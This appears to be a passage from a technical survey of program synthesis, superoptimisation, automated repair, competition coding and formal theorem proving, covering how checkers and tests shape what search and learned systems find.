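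Sketch can also complete a trick that the programmer only partly remembers. For example, an addition, a negation and a bitwise "and" can isolate the lowest 0 in a binary word. Given the pattern ~(x + `??`) & (x + `??`), Sketch found the constants 0 and 1 in less than a second. It then adapted the pattern to find the lowest 1. The programmer had to supply the pattern, though, and the guarantee covers only inputs up to a chosen size. For a routine that reverses a linked list, Sketch needed less than a minute with a size limit of four, but a program that passes such a check could still fail on a longer list.

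### Programs faster than expert code

A superoptimiser starts from a program that already works and looks for the shortest or fastest one that does the same thing. The original program is the specification, so nobody has to write a separate one. In *Superoptimizer* (1987), Massalin described a system that tried every sequence of machine instructions from a chosen set, starting with the shortest.

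One of its targets was the signum function, which returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. The compiler needed nine instructions. According to Massalin, most programmers would use eight, and clever ones could manage with six. The superoptimiser found a version with four, and without any conditional jumps:

- Double x, which moves its sign bit into the processor's carry flag.
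- Subtract a second register from itself and then subtract the carry. The register now holds −1 if x is negative and 0 otherwise.
- Negate the doubled x, which sets the carry flag unless x was zero.
- Double the second register and add the carry. The result is −2 + 1 = −1 for a negative number, 0 for zero and 0 + 1 = 1 for a positive number.

Massalin's first checker compared programs as logical formulas. It handled about 40 programs a second, which limited the search to programs of three instructions. Running each candidate on selected inputs raised the speed to 50,000 a second and made it feasible to search for programs of about a dozen instructions. For the signum function, the inputs were −1000, 0 and 456, followed by every whole number from −1024 to 1024. Massalin then stopped using the logical check, read the surviving programs by hand, and had not yet found a wrong one. The programs'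 short length probably helped, because four instructions can encode very few of two thousand answers individually.

Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, gave up exhaustive search to reach longer programs. Their system, STOKE, makes random changes to a program. It always keeps a change that lowers the following cost, and sometimes keeps one that raises it:

> cost = (how wrong the outputs are) + (how slow the program is)

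A theorem prover can prove that two short programs are equivalent, but it completed well under 100 checks a second. STOKE therefore runs each candidate on test inputs, 32 by default, at nearly 500,000 runs a second, and counts the wrong bits in the output. It calls the theorem prover only when every bit is right. If the prover finds a difference, the input that exposes it becomes a new test.

STOKE's best-known result is a version of the encryption library OpenSSL's routine for Montgomery multiplication, an operation on large numbers. It was 16 lines shorter and 1.6 times faster than the output of the gcc compiler at full optimisation, and slightly faster than the library's expert handwritten assembly code. It replaced four multiplications with one. No series of small, correctness-preserving changes connects the two versions, so STOKE first built a correct program from random instructions,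 then made it faster. The prover confirmed that the new program was equivalent to the original. Schkufza and colleagues also believed that it was the fastest possible, but the prover didn't check that.

STOKE's search depended on partial credit. An early version gave no credit for computing the right value in the wrong register, and it did little better than random search in the time the improved version needed to finish. Partial credit was misleading in three of 25 standard bit-manipulation problems. For example, rounding a number up to the next power of two gives a result with a single 1 in binary, so a program that always returns zero is wrong by only one bit per test. STOKE got stuck near that program, although it could still improve existing code for the task. It also couldn't optimise across loops, and its code for a linked-list routine was slower than gcc's.

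*Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016) added training to STOKE's search. The original STOKE chose which changes to try using fixed probabilities, whereas the new system learned which to try from the scores of the resulting programs.

### Program repair and the first large failure

Automatic program repair uses a similar loop with a much weaker checker. Its input is a faulty program and a test suite in which at least one test fails. GenProg, the best-known early system, deleted statements or copied them from elsewhere in the same program, kept the variants that passed more tests, and combined and changed those again. It stopped when a variant passed every test. Its developers reported in 2012 that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in real software.

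In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches from GenProg and two related systems, RSRepair and AE. They reran the tests, compared the outputs with the correct ones, and then judged whether each surviving patch repaired the defect.

| System | Patches examined | Right output on all tests | Correct | Amount to one deletion |
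|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

*The last column counts patches among those with the right output on all tests.*

GenProg's five correct patches covered 2 of the 105 defects. The 304 patches that failed the rerun had originally passed because of faults in the testing software. For the image library libtiff, 73 of 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited without reporting an error, and did not check its output. For the programming language PHP, the test-running script was itself written in PHP, and GenProg's testing software ran it on the patched version. A patch could therefore break the script that was testing it, and some patches passed because the script crashed.

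Even with the testing software corrected, 105 of GenProg's remaining 110 patches were wrong. Nearly all of them were equivalent to deleting a block of code or returning early from a function. Typically, one test exercised a faulty feature and no test required the feature to work, so removing it made the failure go away. One set of patches removed a faulty overflow check from libtiff, which reopened a security hole that could let a remote attacker run code. Removing functionality passed the tests on many different problems, as theory predicts for errors that repeat.

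Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It passed the tests for 27 defects and correctly repaired three, while GenProg passed them for 18 and repaired two. They also reran GenProg after fixing the testing software and adding tests that exposed its earlier mistakes. It found 13 new patches, all wrong, and found none once two more tests were added. Better tests therefore removed the false positives without leading to any correct repairs. This was partly because of GenProg's search. Another system's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the defects, but only three of those patches were in GenProg's. The search also had little partial credit to guide it, because most of the faulty programs already passed every test but one.

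The 105 defects can't show how far a patch generalises, because each has only one test suite. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, also from 2015, Smith, Barr and colleagues collected 998 faulty programs that students had written for six assignments in an introductory course. Each assignment had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the requirements, and a tool generated most of the other to cover every branch of a model solution. They gave the instructor's tests to GenProg and RSRepair (under its earlier name, TrpAutoRepair) and held back the others.

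The median patch from each system passed all of the instructor's tests but only 75% of the held-out ones. The averages were 68.7% for GenProg and 72.1% for TrpAutoRepair. More thorough training tests led to better patches, and the generated tests led to worse patches than the instructor's did. When a program already passed most of its tests, repair was more likely to break something than to fix it. The model solutions were only 13 to 24 lines long, so the percentages may not apply to large software. The students overfitted about as much as the tools did.

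Lo, Le Goues and co-authors later found that repair tools that analyze what the code means, rather than searching at random, also overfit their tests.

### Learned search before 2025

Two systems from this period show how learning changed the search, although newer models have long overtaken both. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, learned to write small programs from examples of inputs and outputs. After each round of solving problems, it added fragments that its solutions had in common to its language as new commands. It also trained a neural network to predict which commands a problem would need. This is expert iteration with a growing vocabulary, and it relates to Levin's idea that good search needs a compact language. DreamCoder learned to sort lists this way. Its developers estimated that brute-force search in the starting language would have taken more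 than 10⁷² years to find the same program.

DeepMind's AlphaCode brought large language models to programming contests in 2022. It wrote up to a million programs per problem and discarded the more than 99% that failed the few example tests in the problem statement. It then grouped the rest by their outputs on further inputs and submitted at most ten. In simulated entries to ten contests on the website Codeforces, it ranked on average within the top 54.3% of participants. DeepMind trained it mainly on human-written code, so the tests were more important for choosing its answers than for training it.

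AlphaCode's developers also checked their tests by reading one accepted program for each of 50 problems that a smaller version of the model appeared to have solved. With the original tests, about 12 per problem, 62% of these accepted programs were wrong. The developers then made new tests by altering existing inputs, running 30 correct human solutions on them, and keeping an input only if all 30 gave the same output. With about 200 tests per problem, 4% of accepted programs were wrong, or 46% counting those that used too slow a method. The developers called these percentages false positive rates, but they are shares of accepted programs, whereas elsewhere in this text the term means the share of wrong programs that are accepted. Weak tests have since caused trouble in other coding benchmarks, including MBPP and SWE-bench.

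### Competitive programming in 2025 and 2026

Contest problems suit training on verdicts because the judges already have extensive hidden tests. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), from OpenAI, compares two models on the six problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students scored out of 600. The first, o1-ioi, generated 10,000 programs for each part of a problem and chose among them using a strategy that people had designed for the contest. It scored 213 under the normal limit of 50 submissions and 362.14, just above the gold threshold, with 10,000 submissions. The later model, o3, scored 395.64 within the normal limit, generating 1,000 programs per problem and choosing among them in a much simpler way.

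During reinforcement learning, o3 learned part of the strategy that people had built for o1-ioi. For example, it would write a slow but simple solution and compare its outputs with those of a faster one, in effect making its own checker. OpenAI concludes that large-scale reinforcement learning is enough for results at this level. That may be right, but o3 took the test after the contest and had newer training data. The comparison also doesn't show what its base model could have done with as many attempts.

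Large-scale sampling is also very effective by itself. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached gold on the 2025 problems with gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download. They generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour, ranked the groups and submitted programs from each group in turn.

*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports gains from both training and extra work at test time. On the 2025 problems, training on worked solutions and then on verdicts raised a smaller model's score from 130 to 291. A procedure that repeatedly wrote, tested and revised programs raised it to 468, adding slightly more points than the training had. A larger model, whose contest training consisted only of imitating worked solutions, reached 502. A version of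 that model took the 2026 problems during the contest, under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the students, and scored 535.4. The best human score was 498.27, by Xu Qiwen of China (Global Times, *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics*, 2026).

AI has also overtaken the best adult competitors. At the AtCoder World Tour Finals 2026 in Japan, an OpenAI system solved all five problems in the algorithm division and scored 8,300 points, while the runner-up scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). Two of the problems it solved were ones that no human finalist could solve. The system took about three hours to solve one of the hardest problems, after several failed attempts. An OpenAI researcher said that it couldn't have solved most of the set six months earlier.

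Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI also won the other division, in which contestants compete for the highest score on an open-ended problem. The previous year's winner, Przemysław Dębiak, had narrowly beaten an OpenAI model. This time he guessed that people would need at least several more days to match the OpenAI system's score.

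### Which senses of exceeding the record supports

The evidence is strongest for exceeding the checker in the search sense. STOKE found a program that its theorem prover could confirm but could not have produced, and the program was better than the experts' version. This required no training. Contest victories are slightly weaker evidence than they look, because problem setters normally have a solution to an algorithm problem before they write the tests. AtCoder's open-ended division is better evidence, because the judging program can score any entry even if nobody knows the best possible answer.

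None of the systems here was more accurate than its checker. GenProg's patches were correct far less often than its tests indicated, and AlphaCode's false positives fell because the tests improved.

DreamCoder provides some evidence of reach, since no feasible amount of search in its original language would have found the sorting program. However, it worked on small problems that people had chosen, and part of its gain came from changing the language. The contest models' results reflect imitation, newer data and heavy sampling as well as training on verdicts, so they don't show whether the base models could have found the same solutions. They also provide no evidence of transfer, because a program could judge every contest entry.

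## The record in theorem proving: from hand-built search to learned provers

The program-repair systems failed because their tests were weak. Theorem provers have a much better checker, since a program can confirm every step of a formal proof. For decades they had to find proofs using hand-written search rules, but one of them still settled a question that mathematicians had been unable to answer.

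### Search without learning

In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw built the Logic Theorist, which worked backwards from a theorem towards axioms and earlier results. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic, and one of its proofs was neater than theirs.

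In 1965 J. Alan Robinson introduced resolution, a single inference rule that can replace many others. From "A or B" and "not A, or C", it infers "B or C". To prove a theorem, a program adds the theorem's negation to the axioms and applies the rule until it reaches a contradiction. Robinson showed that if the theorem follows from the axioms, some series of these steps produces a contradiction. An exhaustive search will therefore eventually find a proof, but like Levin's method it can take impractically long, because the number of derived statements grows so quickly. Much of the later work went into heuristics for deciding which statements to derive first.

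The best-known success of this approach came in October 1996. A Boolean algebra is a system that obeys the usual laws of "and", "or" and "not". In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three laws were enough to imply all the others. If + stands for "or" and n for "not", two of his laws say that the order and grouping of a sum don't matter, and the third is

> n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

Anyone can check that ordinary logic obeys this equation. The hard part was to show that every system obeying all three laws is a Boolean algebra, and the logician Alfred Tarski was among those who tried. EQP, a program that William McCune wrote at Argonne National Laboratory, found a proof after about eight days of computing. Steve Winker had already shown that one simple extra property would be enough to make such a system Boolean, and EQP derived a property of this kind from the three laws. McCune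 had also tuned the search by hand, but the program produced the proof, which was short enough for people to check.

EQP exceeded its checker in the search sense without any training, since confirming the proof takes a moment and finding it took days.

As proofs get longer, people need a reason to trust the program that checks them. Nicolaas de Bruijn, who began the Automath system in the late 1960s, wanted proofs written out so fully that a small, independent program could check them. In the 1970s Robin Milner's LCF system built a similar safeguard into its programming language. A program could create an object of the type "theorem" only by calling one of a few functions, known as the kernel, each of which applied a rule of logic. Any search procedure could use those functions, and its mistakes would waste time without producing a false theorem. Small kernels have had bugs too, but people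 have far less code to inspect. This design later suited neural networks, because a network's bad guesses, however frequent, don't make the check less reliable.

### Learning from checked proofs

In 2018 Cezary Kaliszyk, Josef Urban and two colleagues introduced rlCoP, which learned to guide a simple existing prover. It explored many continuations of a proof, recorded which ones led to success, and trained two predictors on the results, one to estimate which step to try next and the other to estimate the chance of finishing from a given position. It then attempted all the problems again with the new predictors. On 3,252 test problems from a large library of formal mathematics, the original prover solved 1,143. With the same number of inference steps, rlCoP solved 1,354 after its first round of training and 1,624 after its fifth. Three more rounds did not improve the test result further.

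Those predictors chose from a list of legal steps. GPT-f, which Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever built at OpenAI in 2020, used a language model to write the steps itself, so it could produce expressions that appear nowhere in the problem, as mathematical steps often require. It worked in Metamath, an older proof system, and proved about 56% of held-out theorems, compared with 21% for the best earlier system. Its developers also used the outcomes of its searches to train it to estimate which unfinished goals it was likely to prove, and repeating this improved the results. But GPT-f learned about proofs mostly by imitating human ones.

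In 2022, Polu and colleagues relied more on expert iteration, a repeated loop of attempting proofs, checking them and retraining the model. Their main test was miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 formal problems from mathematical olympiads and from school and undergraduate courses, split equally into validation and test sets. With eight attempts per problem, they raised the best result on the validation set from 29.3% to 41.2%. Their models still struggled with proofs that needed more than two or three non-trivial steps in a row.

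HyperTree Proof Search, published the same year by Guillaume Lample and colleagues at Meta, is one of the few systems of the period that allow a clear comparison between search and training. A model trained only on human proofs, combined with the new search, proved 65.4% of a held-out set of Metamath theorems. After the model practised on those theorems and learned from the proofs it found, it proved 82.6%. The second result is weaker evidence about new problems because the model practised on the test statements, although it never saw their human proofs. In Lean, with a similar computing budget, the system raised the best result on a set of miniF2F problems from 31% to 42%, roughly the level at which a quite different training loop had also stopped.

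### How AlphaProof trained

Expert iteration needs statements at many levels of difficulty, and people had written few of them in Lean. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaProof addressed this shortage by translating problems automatically. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), a version of the company's Gemini model translated about a million problems from ordinary language. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that this produced 80 million formal statements, an average of about 80 per problem.

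Many automatic translations are unfaithful, but they can still be useful for training. If a translation changes the problem and the new statement is true, it is still a valid exercise. If the new statement is false, the system can try to disprove it. For example, the earlier claim that n − 1 is always smaller than n is false in Lean because it fails when n is 0. Hubert and colleagues list a disproof rate of 50%, so in about half of the attempts in the main training run, the system tried to prove a statement's negation. Without disproofs, false statements would have produced only uninformative failures.

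AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters and two jobs. It proposes tactics, and it estimates how far a goal is from being proved. It first learned from about 300,000 steps of human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library. DeepMind did not release the code, but Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, rebuilt a small version from the published description. The search works roughly as follows:

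1. Start from the theorem and follow the most promising branch to a goal that is still open. The choice favours good estimates but also branches that the search has rarely tried.
2. Let the network propose several tactics, six in AlphaProof's case. Lean runs each one immediately, and the search discards those that cause an error.
3. Estimate the distance to a proof for each new goal, and update the estimates on the way back to the theorem.
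4. Repeat until no goal is left or the budget runs out.

Some tactics split a goal into several. A proof by induction, for example, needs a base case and an induction step, and the search can work on them separately but must prove both. NanoProof gives a finished proof a reward of −d, where d is the depth of the proof tree. If the base case takes one tactic after the split and the induction step takes five, the depth is 6 and the reward is −6. Training therefore favours proofs that split a problem into short, independent parts. Only proofs that Lean accepts count, and the depth adds a preference among them.

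AlphaProof also chose which of the 80 million statements to attempt, using a rule that gave full weight to those at the edge of its ability. A statement's weight dropped to a tenth after eight attempts without success and to a thousandth after twelve proofs in a row, and a disproved statement was never tried again. The search budget for each statement started at 250 steps and grew by 17% with each failure, reaching its limit of 16,000 after 27 failures. This approach fits the theory of learning from verdicts, in which the best problems are those that a model solves about half the time.

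### Training on a single hard problem

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continued to train after receiving the problem, a procedure called test-time reinforcement learning. The system generates up to millions of variants of the problem, attempts them, and trains on the proofs that Lean accepts. A variant of a claim about all whole numbers might cover only even numbers. The system also keeps attempting the original problem until it succeeds.

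Training on variants addresses the case in which every attempt at the original problem fails and the verdicts contain no information. The model can already prove some of the variants, and practice on them can raise its chances on the original. Rute (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for solving a single theorem*, pointed out another advantage before DeepMind had published the details. Training on a problem can help a model apply what it finds in one attempt to later attempts. When a model samples many proofs independently, nothing it finds in one attempt helps the next. A tree search is less wasteful because different attempts share their opening steps, but a discovery on one branch still doesn't help on another.

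The figures below, from Hubert and colleagues, show how many past Olympiad problems AlphaProof solved with different amounts of computing. A TPU-day is one day of computing on a TPU, one of Google's AI chips.

| Method | Computing per problem | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 2 TPU-minutes | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| Tree search | 12 TPU-hours | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
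| With test-time training | 50 TPU-days | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| With test-time training | 500 TPU-days | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

The second row used 360 times as much computing as the first, and the third used 100 times as much as the second. In algebra, the extra search in the second row added 8 percentage points, and the switch to test-time training in the third added 15. In number theory, the gains were 23 and 9 points. Test-time training therefore seems to add something in algebra that more search did not, but the table has no row for 50 TPU-days of search alone, so we can't tell from it how much of the gain came from learning. The results show a clearer limit in combinatorics, where AlphaProof failed on four in five problems even with 500 TPU-days for each.

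### The 2024 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 AlphaProof and a separate geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, attempted the problems after people had translated them into formal language by hand. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. The students had two sessions of four and a half hours, while the systems solved one problem within minutes and needed up to three days for others.

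Four of the problems asked contestants to find an answer before proving it. The team got these answers from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, rather than from AlphaProof's search. Gemini generated hundreds of candidates and guessed all four answers correctly, according to a passage from the paper that a participant quotes in Wieser's *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025). AlphaProof then failed to prove one of the four, a combinatorics problem. A checker that only matches final answers would have accepted the correct guess as a full solution to that problem.

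Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025) collected outside experts' reactions when the full paper appeared in *Nature*. The computer scientist Ramón López de Mántaras noted that the method needed expensive specialised training and days of computing for the hardest problems, and that it succeeded in school and undergraduate mathematics, which uses a fairly fixed set of concepts. He saw no sign that such systems would reach advanced research in the short or medium term. The *Nature* paper also reports trouble with other kinds of difficult problem, and the figures for combinatorics confirm this. Results from other systems have since contradicted the forecast about research. By April 2026 a specialised Lean prover called AxiomProver had solved open research conjectures, including Fel's conjecture in algebra, as *Automated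 Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) notes. In November Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis in a Lean-checked proof, as Hindustan Times reported.

Kripner and Straka's small version shows that the design can work with much less computing. After supervised training, they ran the loop of proving and retraining for 45 hours on about 97,000 automatically translated statements. The resulting system solved 50.8% of miniF2F's test half with 16 attempts per problem. They estimate that this took about a ninetieth of the computing used for HyperTree Proof Search and less than a ten-thousandth of that used for AlphaProof. They had enough computing to test only one search technique in isolation. Forcing the network to propose tactics that begin differently added 2 percentage points at a small search budget. Lean accepts correct proofs that contain useless steps,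 so the system also had to remove such steps, which appeared in 59% of its proofs longer than one tactic.

### Seed-Prover 1.5 and the procedure around it

By 2025 some language models could write rigorous proofs in ordinary language, and formal provers lagged behind them. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (Jiangjie Chen, Wenxiang Chen and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance, compares two systems. DeepSeekMath-V2, which writes informal proofs, had a nearly perfect score on the 2024 Putnam, a very hard contest for North American undergraduates. The formal prover AlphaProof had solved only 56% of PutnamBench, a collection of formal versions of past Putnam problems that are easier on average.

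ByteDance's prover works more like a person using Lean than like a tree search. It reasons in ordinary language, searches Mathlib for useful theorems, runs small calculations in Python, and submits one lemma at a time to Lean. It stores each accepted lemma for later use. In training, the reward was 1 if Lean accepted a complete proof and −1 otherwise. Over more than 1,000 training steps, the share of training problems it solved rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, while the average number of tool calls fell from about 15 to 10. Accuracy at a fixed number of attempts also kept rising on a sample of 200 PutnamBench problems, which were not in the training data, so it is reasonable to credit the training with a real improvement.

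However, this doesn't show that training enabled the model to prove statements beyond the starting model's ability. Before training, ByteDance removed every statement the starting model could not prove under any kind of prompt, along with those it proved too easily. This made the training efficient, but it meant the model trained only on problems it could already solve occasionally. It is unknown whether the starting model would have solved the extra Putnam problems with many more attempts.

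ByteDance then placed the prover inside a larger procedure for hard problems:

1. A second model writes a proof in ordinary language.
2. A third model turns it into a Lean outline, in which the main argument is complete but the lemmas have no proofs yet.
3. The prover tries to prove or disprove each lemma.
4. If a lemma is false, the outline goes back for revision. If it is merely too hard, the procedure starts again from step 1 with that lemma as the problem.

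The prover alone solved 359 of 660 PutnamBench problems, with eight runs per problem and up to eight restarts in each run. The full procedure solved 580. On a set of 100 problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams or beyond, the prover alone solved 10 and the full procedure solved 33. The number of solved problems grew roughly with the logarithm of the compute used, and some proofs took more than two days.

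The difference of 221 problems cannot all be attributed to search, because the procedure also adds two trained models. The model that writes outlines learned both from Lean, which checked that the outline held together, and from a language model, which judged whether the lemmas were true and easier than the original problem. The language model makes mistakes, but in the finished system they can only waste effort, because Lean checks the complete proof. AlphaProof's training did not combine the two kinds of judgement in the way ByteDance's system did.

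The system solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam within nine hours. Its developers thought it could not yet contribute to mathematics as human experts do, because research usually means finding, combining and extending many papers, while contest problems require no knowledge of particular papers.

### Using more of the checker's output

When Lean rejects a proof, it also reports where the proof failed and why, but most training reduces this feedback to a single number. The counterexamples in Sketch showed that a checker can be much more useful when it gives the reason for a rejection, and two projects from 2026 tried to use Lean's error messages in a similar way.

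Li, Tian and Wang (2026), in *Compile to Compress*, noticed that different wrong proofs often fail in the same way. For one prover, three kinds of message accounted for more than half of the errors on miniF2F. They therefore trained models to repair proofs, using examples that paired a proof Lean had rejected, and its error message, with an accepted proof for the same problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote explanations of how to get from the rejected proof to the accepted one. They then used expert iteration to improve the models' repairs further. At test time, the search could either begin a new proof or repair an old one.

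Their results for Goedel-Prover-V2, a prover with 32 billion parameters, were as follows:

| Training | Search at test time | PutnamBench problems solved, 64 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | New proofs only | 32 | 41 |
| On more solved problems | New proofs only | 28 | 44 |
| On repairs | New proofs and repairs, chosen at random | 63 | 104 |
| On repairs | New proofs and repairs, chosen by a trained predictor | 63 | 110 |

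More of the ordinary training made almost no difference. Repair training and repair search together more than doubled the score, but the table does not show their separate effects. A breakdown of the miniF2F results comes closer to separating them. The original model had solved 206 of the 244 test problems with 64 new proofs for each. By the percentages that Li and colleagues report, the model trained on repairs solved 204 when it could only write new proofs, and 212 when the predictor chose what to repair. The training had not made the model better at writing proofs from scratch, and helped only when the search gave it errors to correct. However, these are small differences on an easy benchmark, and the training also used explanations by Claude, so the model did not learn from Lean alone.

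The repairs rarely worked. On the hardest miniF2F problems, the trained model fixed the most frequent error, an unfinished goal, 0.34% of the time. A misapplied name or type is often a local slip, but when an automatic tactic fails to find a contradiction, the whole argument may be wrong, and the error message looks equally precise in both cases.

Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, used the location of the error instead. In ordinary RLVR, every step of a rejected proof receives the same penalty. Their method finds the first step Lean marks as faulty and gives that step and all later ones a lower reward than the earlier steps. If a ten-step proof first fails at step 7, the first six steps receive the milder penalty. On miniF2F's test half, this raised one model's score from 56.7% to 59.2% with 64 attempts, and another's from 57.2%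 to 57.8%. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, one score rose by 0.8 points and the other fell by 0.1.

Lean's step-level verdicts may help so little because they show only that a step is legal, and a legal step can lead nowhere. A prover could rewrite an equation back and forth forever without making an error. In NanoProof's search, 18% of the otherwise valid tactics led back to a goal that the search was already trying to prove.

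### Two benchmarks at their ceiling

MiniF2F is no longer a useful measure of the best systems. Kripner and Straka list scores of 88.1% for Goedel-Prover-V2 with 32 attempts and 99.6% for the first Seed-Prover, which would be all but one of the 244 test problems.

Provers also solved all of PutnamBench, faster than its creators expected. In July 2024 Tsoukalas (2024) announced that the methods they had tested could together solve only one of its 640 Lean problems. The slides for *PutnamBench* predicted that progress would require significant breakthroughs in planning proofs and using existing libraries. The benchmark later grew to 672 problems. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2025) reported 637 solutions in December 2025, and the company's system had solved 668 in January 2026 and all 672 by 25 August. *Numina Fuse*, a paper on automatic formalisation, lists five systems with perfect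 scores at the end of September.

The perfect score required a great deal of search. According to Logical Intelligence, Aleph called Lean an average of 2,538 times per problem, and 37,061 times for the most demanding one. The average cost was $74, but one problem cost $1,469, and the company raised the budget in stages for problems Aleph had not yet solved. The result shows what a system can do with many calls to the checker and a large budget, so it isn't comparable with earlier provers' results from single attempts. The company had also specialised Aleph in proving properties of code, and has not published a test of how much that training contributed.

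Aleph also found 28 problems whose formal statements didn't match the English originals, and it proposed corrections. The company's staff checked each one, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted them all. A prover can exceed a kernel in accuracy only when the formal statement is wrong, as it was for about 4% of this benchmark. Aleph could detect these errors only because it had the English text, which the kernel never receives.

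Another qualification is that when a Putnam problem asks for a value, the formal version usually includes it, so the system only has to prove it correct, while a human contestant has to find it first. Four of the five perfect scores were achieved on statements that included the answers, the exception being the score by a system called Midas Prover.

General-purpose models have reduced the need for specialised provers. G-Research's *The Three Horsemen* (2025) tested ordinary coding agents with simple instructions on PutnamBench. The best recipe solved 213 problems, enough for third place on the leaderboard at the time. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) describes a system built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with added tools for searching Mathlib and inspecting unfinished proofs. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* reports that this system and AxiomProver each solved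 all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam. According to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, AxiomProver solved eight by the end of the contest and the other four over the following days.

These newer results make it harder to say what training on Lean's pass-or-fail checks contributes, because companies train general models on code, informal mathematics and many kinds of checked task, and seldom publish the mixture. The proofs AlphaProof learned from, by contrast, had either come from Mathlib or passed Lean's check. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether a small prover with a classical tree search could match a large general model given the same computing power.

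Newer benchmarks leave more room for improvement. The developers of Lean run a public leaderboard of hard theorems, most of which have known informal proofs that a system must turn into formal ones. ProofBench tests systems on 100 private problems at advanced undergraduate and graduate level and allows 40 rounds of work on each. The research organisation Epoch AI tracks its results.

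## The record in formal verification of programs

A mathematical prover usually receives a statement that people have already thought through. Program verification also requires someone to write the code and specify exactly what it should do. People did this by hand for decades, and outsiders have tested the verified programs thoroughly enough to show the limits of the guarantees. Since 2025, researchers have also trained language models on the results from program verifiers.

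### What a verifier has to prove

From a routine's code and its contract, the precondition and postcondition, a verifier derives proof obligations, logical statements which together imply that the code meets the contract. Max Tan's MIT thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, illustrates this with a Dafny routine that adds the numbers from 1 to n:

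```
method SumN(n: nat) returns (s: nat)
  ensures s == n * (n + 1) / 2
{
  var i := 0;
  s := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant 0 <= i <= n
    invariant s == i * (i + 1) / 2
  {
    i := i + 1;
    s := s + i;
  }
}
```

The `ensures` line is the postcondition. The only precondition is that n is a whole number and not negative, which the type `nat` expresses. Dafny can't run the loop for every n, so it relies on the two invariants and proves three things about them:

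- They hold on entry. Both i and s are 0, and 0 = 0 × 1 / 2.
- Each pass preserves them. A pass adds i + 1 to s, and i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2, which is the same formula with i + 1 in place of i.
- They imply the postcondition on exit. The loop stops when i is no longer below n. Since i is also at most n, it equals n, and the second invariant becomes the postcondition.

If the programmer leaves out the first invariant, Dafny can prove only that i is at least n when the loop ends, so it rejects the routine even though the code is correct.

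### Verified by hand, tested from outside

CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed from the mid-2000s. They used the proof assistant Coq to prove that the machine code it produces behaves as the C program allows. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof that the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel of roughly 8,700 lines of C, implements an abstract description of what the kernel should do. The proof assumes that the compiler, the hardware and some assembly code are correct. *Re:Form* (2025), a paper on training models in Dafny, puts the effort behind the proof at about 20 person-years.

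Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and two colleagues independently tested CompCert in a 2011 study. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs, which they compiled with different compilers to compare the results. They found more than 325 bugs in the compilers they tested. Some were in CompCert, but they found no wrong-code bugs in the optimisation passes that its proof covered, where other compilers had many bugs. CompCert's wrong code came mainly from its front end, which reads the C source and was unverified at the time. After repairs, about six processor-years of further testing found no more wrong code.

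In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and three colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, programs that coordinate several computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to users. Most of the bugs were in unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, and others were in the specifications and the verification tools. They also looked specifically for errors in the protocols that the proofs covered and found none.

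These studies can't prove that the verified parts are free of error, but both teams searched hard and found errors only in the assumptions and the unverified code. Testers of a verified program can therefore focus on those two places.

### Training on the verifier's verdicts

Twenty person-years for one small kernel is a strong reason to automate the work. The main experiments in training models on verifier feedback had these results:

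| Experiment | What the model writes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Re:Form*, 14B model, unfamiliar programs | Specifications for existing code | 8.3% | 14.0% |
| Tan, 7B model, original tasks | Code and proof | 2.2% * | 58.1% * |
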